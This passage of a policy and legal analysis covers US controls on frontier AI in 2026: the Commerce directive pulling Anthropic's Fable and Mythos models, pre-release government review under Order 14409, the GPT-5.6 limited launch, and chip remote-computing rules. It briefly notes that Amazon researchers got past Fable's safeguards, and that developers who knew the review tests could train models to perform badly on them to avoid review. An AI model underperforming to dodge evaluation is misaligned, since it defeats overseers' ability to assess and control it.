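But the risk of diversion cannot easily justify everything in the letter. It could support a licence requirement for resellers, anonymous accounts or companies with links to Chinese intelligence. It is a much weaker reason to require one for a British hospital, a Canadian programmer or Anthropic's own safety researchers, yet Lutnick treated all of them alike. The regulation also refers to "specific" exports, a word that means almost nothing if it covers every export to every foreign person. A worldwide requirement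 would therefore be difficult to defend for long, even if a court accepted it as a brief emergency measure.

### Whether using the models was an export

Both authorities apply only to exports and similar transfers, so Lutnick's letter also depended on the claim that letting someone use a model counts as one. Commerce had not previously treated online access to software as an export, and Mayer Brown believes the letter may have been Commerce's first attempt to control an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code.

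The case for Commerce starts from the fact that technology can be exported without any object crossing a border. An American engineer who answers a foreign client's technical question by telephone may be exporting technology, even though her expertise stays in the United States. Similarly, a model's weights stay on a US server while its answers let foreign users benefit from what it has learned. Reddie describes this as treating access to an AI capability like access to controlled technical knowledge.

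Rozenshtein argues that his theory about individual answers applies to Fable because some of its answers could help a foreign user develop or use controlled hacking tools. Anthropic cannot know in advance which answers those will be, so it depends on its filters to stop them. If the filters don't work, a ban on all foreign access may be the only way to keep controlled answers from reaching foreign users. He considers the government's legal framework plausible, but thinks the case for a ban this broad depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

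The case against Commerce is that an engineer advising a foreign client exports only what she tells the client, not all her expertise, and needs no licence to discuss uncontrolled subjects. By the same reasoning, a model exports only its answers. Yet Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves and did not name any type of answer. Mayer Brown points out that he also did not identify which controlled items the models were necessary to develop, produce or use, so it is hard to tell which of Fable's answers would count as controlled technology. Even for cybersecurity, the EAR's controls on technology for hacking tools exempt vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents, which cover much of the work that Moussouris described.

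Commerce could also cite the risk of distillation, but most users never try to copy a model, so that risk would better justify restricting suspected distillers than restricting everyone.

Commerce could probably defend a licence requirement for certain cybersecurity answers, but requiring a licence for all foreign use fits the existing rules poorly. Harvard Law Review looked for a better legal basis and found none. Sanctions law exempts informational materials, and Executive Order 13873, an existing emergency order on communications technology, mainly concerns imports from foreign adversaries.

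### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated, but one of its customers, an American legal technology company called Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Legion LegalTech asked a judge to vacate the directive and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

Legion had built its platform with Fable 5 and says it had a contractual right to use the model. It employs developers in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company accuses the government of exceeding its powers under the 2018 export control law and other statutes. Legion also argues that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

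To bring the case, Legion must show that the government caused its loss. The government could respond that Lutnick never told Anthropic to cut off American companies, and that Anthropic chose to do so. Legion anticipated this in its complaint, writing that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had complied under threat of enforcement. Legion must also persuade the court that the directive is open to judicial review, since Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual law on challenges to agencies.

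The withdrawal created another problem for Legion's case because, once Fable returned on July 1, there was no ban left for a judge to lift. Federal courts normally dismiss a case when they can no longer give the plaintiff anything useful, but they make exceptions if the government might repeat what it did. Kessler gave Legion some support for an exception when he told the House committee that BIS still has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a ruling or a dismissal. If the court dismisses the case without deciding whether access is an export, Commerce could send another developer a similar letter with the same legal uncertainty.

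### Why Anthropic could not sort users by nationality

Online services rarely know their users' citizenship. An internet address gives an approximate location, and a payment card shows where it was issued. Neither shows whether someone in Chicago is an American, a permanent resident or a German on a work visa, and under the directive only the German needed a licence. Business accounts are even harder to check. Anthropic may know which company is paying but not who its employees are, and the company may have built Fable into a product for its own customers.

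The directive took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to collect identity documents. It might still have served a few large customers who could vouch for their employees, as defence contractors already do for controlled data. Reddie suggests that shutting down completely may also have served a political purpose. But Anthropic risked criminal penalties for a mistake and had only hours to decide.

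Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew all this and used export controls to take Fable away from Americans as well. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw both models entirely, which supports that interpretation. Export law doesn't directly let Commerce decide which American products Americans may use at home, but by making foreign access illegal overnight, Commerce ended Americans' access too without having to claim that power.

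Developers might find it easier to comply with a future restriction if they verified users' identities beforehand. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of AI users. But verifying hundreds of millions of people would be expensive and intrusive. People can also forge documents, and a verified American can pass answers to anyone. The June 26 exemption avoided much of this difficulty because Lutnick approved particular organisations along with their foreign employees, so those organisations did not have to sort their staff by citizenship.

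#### Foreign staff and the repair

The directive also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing the models that the government wanted the company to fix. Many of its staff are foreign-born, and some needed the models for their work. Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude the researchers best able to repair the safeguards, and that a lasting rule of this kind would make it very hard for American developers to recruit abroad.

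Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic still finished the new classifier by June 30, though the restriction may have slowed the work. Commerce could have avoided the problem by exempting existing staff from the start, as the Diffusion Rule had done for most employees of companies in favoured countries.

#### Defenders and allied customers

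The shutdown also removed a tool that security teams were using to find flaws before attackers did. Glasswing partners, including American organisations that no one suspected of anything, lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss also set back the cyber capabilities of US allies. Attackers could still use Kimi K2.7 and the other models that had matched Fable on Amazon's examples. If Mythos 5 was far ahead of these models, the directive took a large advantage away from the defenders Anthropic had chosen as trustworthy.

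Foreign companies also learned that the US government could switch off an American model without notice. European officials and companies had worried about such leverage before June. The administration had been running a programme to promote exports of American AI. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said the directive showed that the programme's strategy was "no longer relevant to decision makers", according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, told Axios that export controls always encourage customers to look for other suppliers.

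Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) suggests that the directive could give Chinese models some momentum. The ban lasted less than three weeks, which was probably too short for many customers to switch. But a hospital or bank that depends on a model now has to consider what it would do if it suddenly lost access, and running an open-weight model on its own servers is one obvious backup.

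## From voluntary review to government say over releases, June to November 2026

Ten days before the Fable directive, President Trump signed Order 14409, which invited but did not require developers to show the government their most powerful models before release. But by the end of June, officials had got OpenAI to launch a new model only to government-approved customers, and in August the White House finished a review process it refused to publish. Critics on the left and the right argue that the government now licenses frontier models without a licensing law. The White House insists companies make their own decisions.

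### What Order 14409 provides

The order, as printed in the Federal Register (*Executive Order 14409*, 2026), mentions "new national security considerations" but does not name any model. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the order to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April and gave only to selected partners. The timing fits that account. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by early May White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their plans, and that some officials wanted the government to get new models first but not to block their release. Disputes within the administration over how strict the programme should be then delayed the order for weeks.

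The order applies to "covered frontier models". Trump left the exact definition to officials, who had 60 days to develop classified tests of cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count. The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others.

A developer could look up the Diffusion Rule's threshold, but this threshold is classified. The tests also measure only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

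The order describes three things a developer may do:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Earlier drafts allowed 90 days. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* cites reports that the cut to 30 was critical in winning over sceptical companies. It also notes that the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though they are commonly misread as ending when the public gets it. Trump did not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners could have the model to themselves. If the developer agreed, a model could therefore stay with the government and a few chosen companies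 indefinitely.

The order also promises to protect developers' secrets. It makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the details to the framework. The Congressional Research Service points out that participating companies might face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attacks on its safeguards. The answers would be valuable to a rival.

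#### The clause on licensing

Under the order's best-known clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is weaker than a ban on licensing, because officials can still use their powers under other laws, which a separate clause expressly preserves. Lutnick based the Fable directive on export law, so he did not violate the order's wording, although he plainly departed from its spirit.

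The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that thought officials were running a mandatory scheme could not sue them for breaking Trump's promise and would need some other legal ground.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the Fable directive, and the White House had previewed the model's capabilities. In late June the White House's cyber and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the initial release to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

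Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24. Axios reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Sources cited by Tom's Hardware said he warned Altman more bluntly not to release it publicly without approval. Only 12 days earlier, Lutnick had signed the letter that took Fable offline, so Altman had good reason to take even the milder version seriously.

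OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to 20 partners on June 26. Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). He wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but he didn't like "the government picking the customers", as quoted by teiss. OpenAI said this arrangement should not become the long-term default, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

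Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5 the same day. Anthropic was under a licence requirement and OpenAI had only received a request, but in both cases the government had a say in who could use the model.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A White House official disputed that description, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI set the public launch for July 9, 13 days after the preview.

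The official was right about the law, since neither the order nor any published rule required OpenAI to get permission. But OpenAI had wanted an open launch, announced that it was holding back at the government's request, and went ahead only after more tests and meetings with officials. In its denial, the White House didn't say what would have happened if the company had refused.

### Choosing who gets early access

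Before the summer, developers chose their own early users through cybersecurity programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was taking over this decision, relying on two people familiar with the matter. One of them expected developers to need explicit government approval for each partner from then on. The White House again replied that it does not approve releases and that any testing or meetings are voluntary.

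That week the administration also launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Trump had called for in Order 14409. One of CNBC's sources said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. Under the order, the clearinghouse only coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. But the order's section on frontier models has the government "collaborate" with developers to select trusted partners, and officials may have read that word broadly.

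A bank with early access to a powerful hacking model can fix its own security flaws before criminals have anything comparable, while other banks have to wait. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), roughly 100 organisations had access by early August, but officials had published no criteria for choosing them. De Mooy worries that researchers, smaller companies and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate for a place.

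### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official announced that the review framework was complete. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Trump's order classified the tests and the threshold for covered models but not the framework, so many people expected the White House to publish it. The official said the government doesn't have to "broadcast" something just because it is unclassified.

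White House staff went through the framework with invited companies the next day. What outsiders know about it comes mostly from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They described these main features:

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
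- It excludes open models and does not restrict them after release.
- During the review of up to 30 days, models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on access by employees.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This makes the tests more relevant to the model the public will get, but leaves less time to fix any serious problems.

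The limit on employees may be the most unusual part. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets it as restricting how a developer's own staff could use their model while officials examined it. If so, fewer insiders could steal or misuse the model during those weeks. But the restriction could also slow the engineers who have to fix the problems testers find.

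#### Complaints about secrecy

Companies that were not at the briefing may stay out of the programme because they don't know what they would be agreeing to, according to Semafor. Some that work with open-weight models told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model. They also disagreed about whether the exclusion of open-weight models helped them. It spares them a government review, but customers might prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The exclusion may not last, since officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

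In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy favours large developers because they have read the rules and most of their competitors have not. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Lawfare ran *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). One question it raises is whether developers in the programme may share their models with foreign governments.

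There is good reason for some secrecy, since developers who knew the exact tests could train a model to do badly on them and avoid review, and hostile states could learn which attacks worry American officials most. But De Mooy points out that export officials have long published the encryption key lengths and chip speeds that trigger controls while keeping their assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise list the kinds of cyber ability that make a model covered. She also wants a fixed time limit after which the developer may release the model by default, written reasons for any restriction, and a right of appeal to another authority, none of which would reveal how the tests work.

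### Releases in the autumn

In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, and slowed the model's development. "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's own safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

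OpenAI released Astra on September 3 to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme and planned to give paying customers access within days. It kept the model's strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) mentions no government role in the launch, unlike Axios' coverage of GPT-5.6. Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

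| Model | What happened | Publicly stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic withdrew both on June 12 and had restored Fable by July 1 | A licence requirement from Commerce |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI launched it to 20 partners on June 26 and set a public launch for July 9 | A government request |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI delayed it in August and released it in stages from September 3 | OpenAI's own safety policy |
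| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI decided in September not to release it | OpenAI's own safety concerns |

Officials may have reviewed Astra privately. Because the framework was secret and CAISI no longer published its research, outsiders had little way of knowing which of the autumn's models the government had examined or what it had asked developers to change.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Trump's order does not forbid developers to release a model without approval, or punish those that do. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration has assembled the equivalent of a licensing system from separate pieces. In its view, officials set the standards, decide who gets early access and control when the public gets the model, while the Fable directive is an implicit threat to any company that refuses. (Adam Conner wrote both this analysis and the Lawfare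 article, so they are not independent judgements.)

Commentators who usually favour less regulation agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, called the programme a de facto involuntary licensing regime and said that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the programme could prove "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

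Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, subject to disclosure and court review. He worries about what officials could do with unwritten rules. For example, they could secretly treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold up one company's model while letting a competitor's through. He presents these as hypotheticals and offers no evidence that either has happened.

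#### The case that it is cooperation

Anthropic and OpenAI had been letting the government test their models before release since 2024, long before anyone could accuse officials of using Fable as a threat. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, defended such early sharing in May, arguing that a few weeks' notice would let the government identify threats without any new law. It also warned that a regulatory choke point would inevitably become a political weapon.

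Developers also have reasons to want government involvement. An OpenAI executive told Politico, in remarks quoted by Just Security, that the company planned to lobby for mandatory evaluations because no single laboratory should make such decisions alone. A developer that shares a model early gets expert testing, including from agencies with classified knowledge of foreign hackers. If something goes wrong later, the developer can point out that the government had examined the model too.

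Just Security agrees that leading developers benefit, but argues that they can use the government's authority to look responsible while keeping out competitors, and that companies with good access to the White House may prefer informal deals to a statute. That would help explain why OpenAI accepted the GPT-5.6 limits with fairly mild complaints. On this view, even genuine cooperation between officials and large companies can harm everyone else.

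The evidence for licensing is strongest for June and July, when officials approved GPT-5.6 customers one by one and OpenAI said publicly that it would have preferred a different launch. The evidence from the autumn is weaker, because OpenAI delayed Astra and held back its successor for its own reasons. Over the summer, the government clearly gained the ability to get a delay when it asked for one, but nobody has shown that it approves every major release.

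### How a voluntary scheme gains force

A company deciding whether to accept a government request has to consider what might happen if it refuses. Suppose that agreeing would delay a launch by *d* days, that a ban would last *D* days, and that refusing would raise the chance of a ban by *p*. Counting only lost days, the company should agree if:

d < p × D

The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days and the Fable controls lasted 18. Based on those durations, agreeing to the preview made sense for OpenAI only if refusing would have raised the chance of a ban by more than about 72 percentage points (13 ÷ 18). But OpenAI agreed before anyone knew how long the Fable ban would last. If it feared a 90-day ban, an increase of about 14 points would have been enough. A ban would also take away a product that customers already relied on, whereas a limited launch only makes them wait.

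Developers also depend on the government for federal contracts, data centre permits and help against foreign competitors. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

Each company that joins also makes it harder for the others to stay out. On June 24, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was publicly urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. Potential users have reason to stay on good terms with officials too. According to Just Security, the law firm A&O Shearman was advising companies within a day of the order to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

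The lack of a formal requirement also makes the scheme much harder to challenge in court, especially if the company has already agreed to the government's request. Just Security expects that judges would quickly block a mandatory permit system with no statute behind it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties to suppress views the government dislikes. That ruling might help a developer if officials demanded changes to a model's political answers, which Conner fears they could do in secret. It would probably not help a developer that officials had only asked to wait for security tests.

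### What review can do for outputs and weights

Review before release is most useful for protecting outputs. Testers may find a jailbreak before millions of people can try it. A limited launch gives defenders time to fix software flaws and makes distillation easier to spot, since a developer can watch 20 known customers much more closely than an anonymous public.

But 30 days of testing can't find every jailbreak. Fable's safeguards had gone through long testing, yet Amazon's researchers got past them within days of release. Developers also keep changing models after launch and connecting them to new tools. De Mooy notes that the most important risks may come from many models working together, which a review of one model at a time will miss.

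Review does less to protect weights, because a thief can steal them as soon as training ends, or earlier from a copy saved during training, while the government's 30 days start only when the developer is nearly ready to launch. Until then, the company may use the model internally for months under whatever security it has chosen. The framework's logs and secure storage apply during the review, and nothing in the public accounts suggests they continue afterwards.

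The programme also applies only to developers that agree to take part, nearly all of them American. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who specialises in AI, told Axios that it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps even among American companies if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly or the review is too short to identify risks.

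Government review gives more people access to sensitive models. Neither the order nor the public accounts of the framework specify whether officials use a model through an API or receive a copy of its weights. API access would expose only the model's answers and perhaps some technical details, but a copy of the weights would be only as safe as the government network that held it. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models where appropriate. These organisations need better defences, but many have few security staff, so taking over one of their accounts might be easier for a spy than breaking into the developer's systems.

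## Chip controls and model controls compared, November 2026

The review of new models depended on developers' cooperation, but the administration's main binding AI rule of the autumn was a chip control that limits how much computing power foreign data centres can rent to Chinese companies. BIS has controlled advanced AI chips since October 2022. Chips are much easier to track than model weights or outputs, yet smugglers still get them into China in large numbers, so model controls would probably be even harder to enforce.

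### The remote-computing rule

Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Chinese laboratory could still rent the same chips from a Malaysian company, for example. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls this kind of cloud access "a path of least resistance" around the chip controls.

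The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the party involved knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS will decide applications case by case.

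"Significant" means more than 12 million units on BIS's scale of total processing power, according to Morrison Foerster. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about four months, but a run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. A Chinese laboratory can therefore still rent enough chips at one site to train a useful model, but not a frontier one. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between two buildings.

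BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online service shows its users. The same chips can train language models, so a data centre relying on this exemption needs a way to check what its customer is running.

#### How the rule reaches remote use

BIS controls the chips' end use, meaning what someone does with them after they leave the United States. It did not declare that logging in to a foreign computer is an export. According to Wiley's alert, the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

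Suppose a Norwegian company imports 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, then agrees to rent them all to a laboratory in Beijing. The company needs a licence for the new arrangement even though the chips stay in the same building, because the export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. It needs one even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. The usual exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of American parts does not remove this requirement.

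BIS could use the same method for weights that an American developer sends to a data centre abroad, because it could attach conditions to that export. The method works poorly for a model that runs in Virginia and answers users in Beijing, because the weights never leave the country. Remote use of chips in American data centres presents the same problem. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would let BIS regulate remote use directly in both cases.

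#### The five added countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that someone will divert them. It excludes companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transactions. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. The exclusion applies only to the country requirement, so Microsoft would still need a licence to rent a large cluster there to a Chinese laboratory.

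BIS says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements could be challenged.

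### Chips, weights, access and answers

The table compares chips with the three parts of a model that the government might try to control.

| | Advanced chips | Model weights | API access | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials count them? | Yes, each chip is a physical object | They can count authorised copies but not stolen ones | They can count accounts, but not always the people behind them | Not in practice, since a service may give billions of answers a day |
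| Can a user copy them? | No, not without advanced factories | Yes, perfectly and cheaply | Users can share or resell accounts | Yes, like any other text |
| Can anyone recall them? | Sometimes, through seizure | No | Yes, the developer can close accounts within hours | No |
| How many suppliers are there? | A few designers, which rely mainly on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC | A few leading closed developers, plus many open-weight ones | The developers, their cloud partners and unofficial resellers | Anyone running a capable enough model |
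| Who can detect a breach? | Exporters, customs officers and inspectors | Mainly the developer, if it notices the theft | Mainly the developer | Mainly the developer, with imperfect filters |
| What does a breach cost? | Large fines, seized goods and sometimes prison | Prison for a thief, if the authorities can arrest one | Fines for an unlicensed provider; usually only a closed account for the user | Potentially huge fines for the developer, but no clear precedent |

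A smuggler who wants 1,000 chips in China has to buy, ship and install all 1,000, and each step may leave invoices, customs forms or witnesses. Someone stealing model weights has to succeed only once, because making more copies costs almost nothing. Stopping only half the chips can therefore still be useful, because the buyer gets half the computing power, but preventing half of all weight thefts does nothing to protect the models that thieves do steal.

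API access is the easiest to take back. Anthropic cut off every Fable user within hours in June, whereas a country that has received chips can keep using them for years. But a customer whose account is closed keeps the answers it has already received, including any it has collected for distillation.

Civil penalties also fit chips better than models. In 2025 the maximum for each export violation was about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials settled a case over about $126 million of shipments for a Chinese chipmaker by paying roughly $252 million, twice their value. Twice the value of a $20 chatbot subscription is only $40, so the maximum penalty would be about $374,000, an amount unrelated to the size of the sale.

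### How well BIS enforces the chip controls

BIS is a small agency. GAO found that its funded positions, which include licensing and other work as well as investigations, rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, and that it had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed. Tom's Hardware's *US Senate finds Commerce Department's efforts to enact bans and sanction inadequate*, describing a December 2024 Senate report, reports 11 export control officers for the whole world.

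The administration now wants to make BIS much larger. Congress gave the agency $235 million for fiscal 2026 (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). For fiscal 2027, BIS requested $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents and 38 engineers who would help with licences and testify in criminal cases (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*). Lutnick told a House subcommittee that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026).

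But in March 2025 the same administration had withheld $20 million of emergency funding from BIS, 10.5 percent of its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. The agency later lost many experienced staff. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story, reports that turnover of nearly 20 percent and months-long reviews cut BIS's licence processing by about 25 percent. BIS was struggling to license a fairly small number of chip exporters, so it could not realistically review the foreign customers of an AI service one by one.

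A June 2026 audit by Commerce's inspector general found that BIS was not consistently checking where controlled exports to China ended up (Salehi 2026, *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight*). Inspectors can at least visit a warehouse and count the servers, but no similar visit would show whether a stolen copy of a model exists.

#### Penalties and smuggling

Kessler told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that penalties before the Trump administration had been "anemic". They have since risen, although government training and outreach for exporters have slowed, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026). In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university. The large penalties fell on established companies with assets in the United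 States, which are much easier to punish than a smuggler's shell company.

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the trade, even though chips are physical objects. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Workers in the scheme had put a fake brand name on the chips.

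The most prominent suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 over possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Commerce requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and its agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore police in June. The Justice Department was still investigating in November 2026.

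In 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. He resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed (ABC News), and Nvidia reinstated him on November 23 (NPR, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, 2026). On December 3 he told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

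Politics has slowed enforcement too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. ABC News quoted Trump as suggesting that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS (2026) said in a press release that Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote-computing rule, an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own regulation.

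BIS has also suspended a 2025 rule that would have extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. Without that rule, a listed company may be able to keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027.

A January 2026 rule allows licences to export certain advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, if the buyer screens its customers for unauthorised remote use. An outside laboratory must test every shipment, and applicants must list remote users from China and several other countries (BIS). The Institute for Security and Technology warns that these sales increase China's ability to develop frontier models and that the conditions are hard to enforce.

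### What foreign models do to a US control

Even a perfectly enforced control on an American model loses much of its value when someone abroad offers a comparable model. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. This roughly matches AISI's 2025 estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cyber abilities.

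A simple calculation gives the time a control might gain:

useful months = foreign lag − months before the control takes effect

If a foreign laboratory needs seven months to match a model and officials take three months to restrict it, the control is useful for about four. In June, Lutnick acted only three days after Fable's release, but Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 could already find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so the control gained no time for that task. The gap may be much wider for the newest abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, so an average gap is a poor guide to whether a specific control is worthwhile.

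Controls can also change the lag. Chip limits make it harder to train a competing model, and better protection against theft and distillation makes it harder to copy an existing one. Z.ai's delayed flagship may be evidence of both effects. But cutting off a foreign hospital's access to Fable would do little to slow a Chinese laboratory, unless the laboratory was using the hospital's account.

Nobody can reverse the release of a good open-weight model, even if someone later discovers that it helps people make weapons. A website can delete the file, but people who have downloaded it can keep running it without contacting the developer, and they can compress it, retrain it and publish it under another name. A US ban on American companies using a Chinese model might reduce business use, but it could not stop a hacker who already had a copy.

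### Buying time or losing customers

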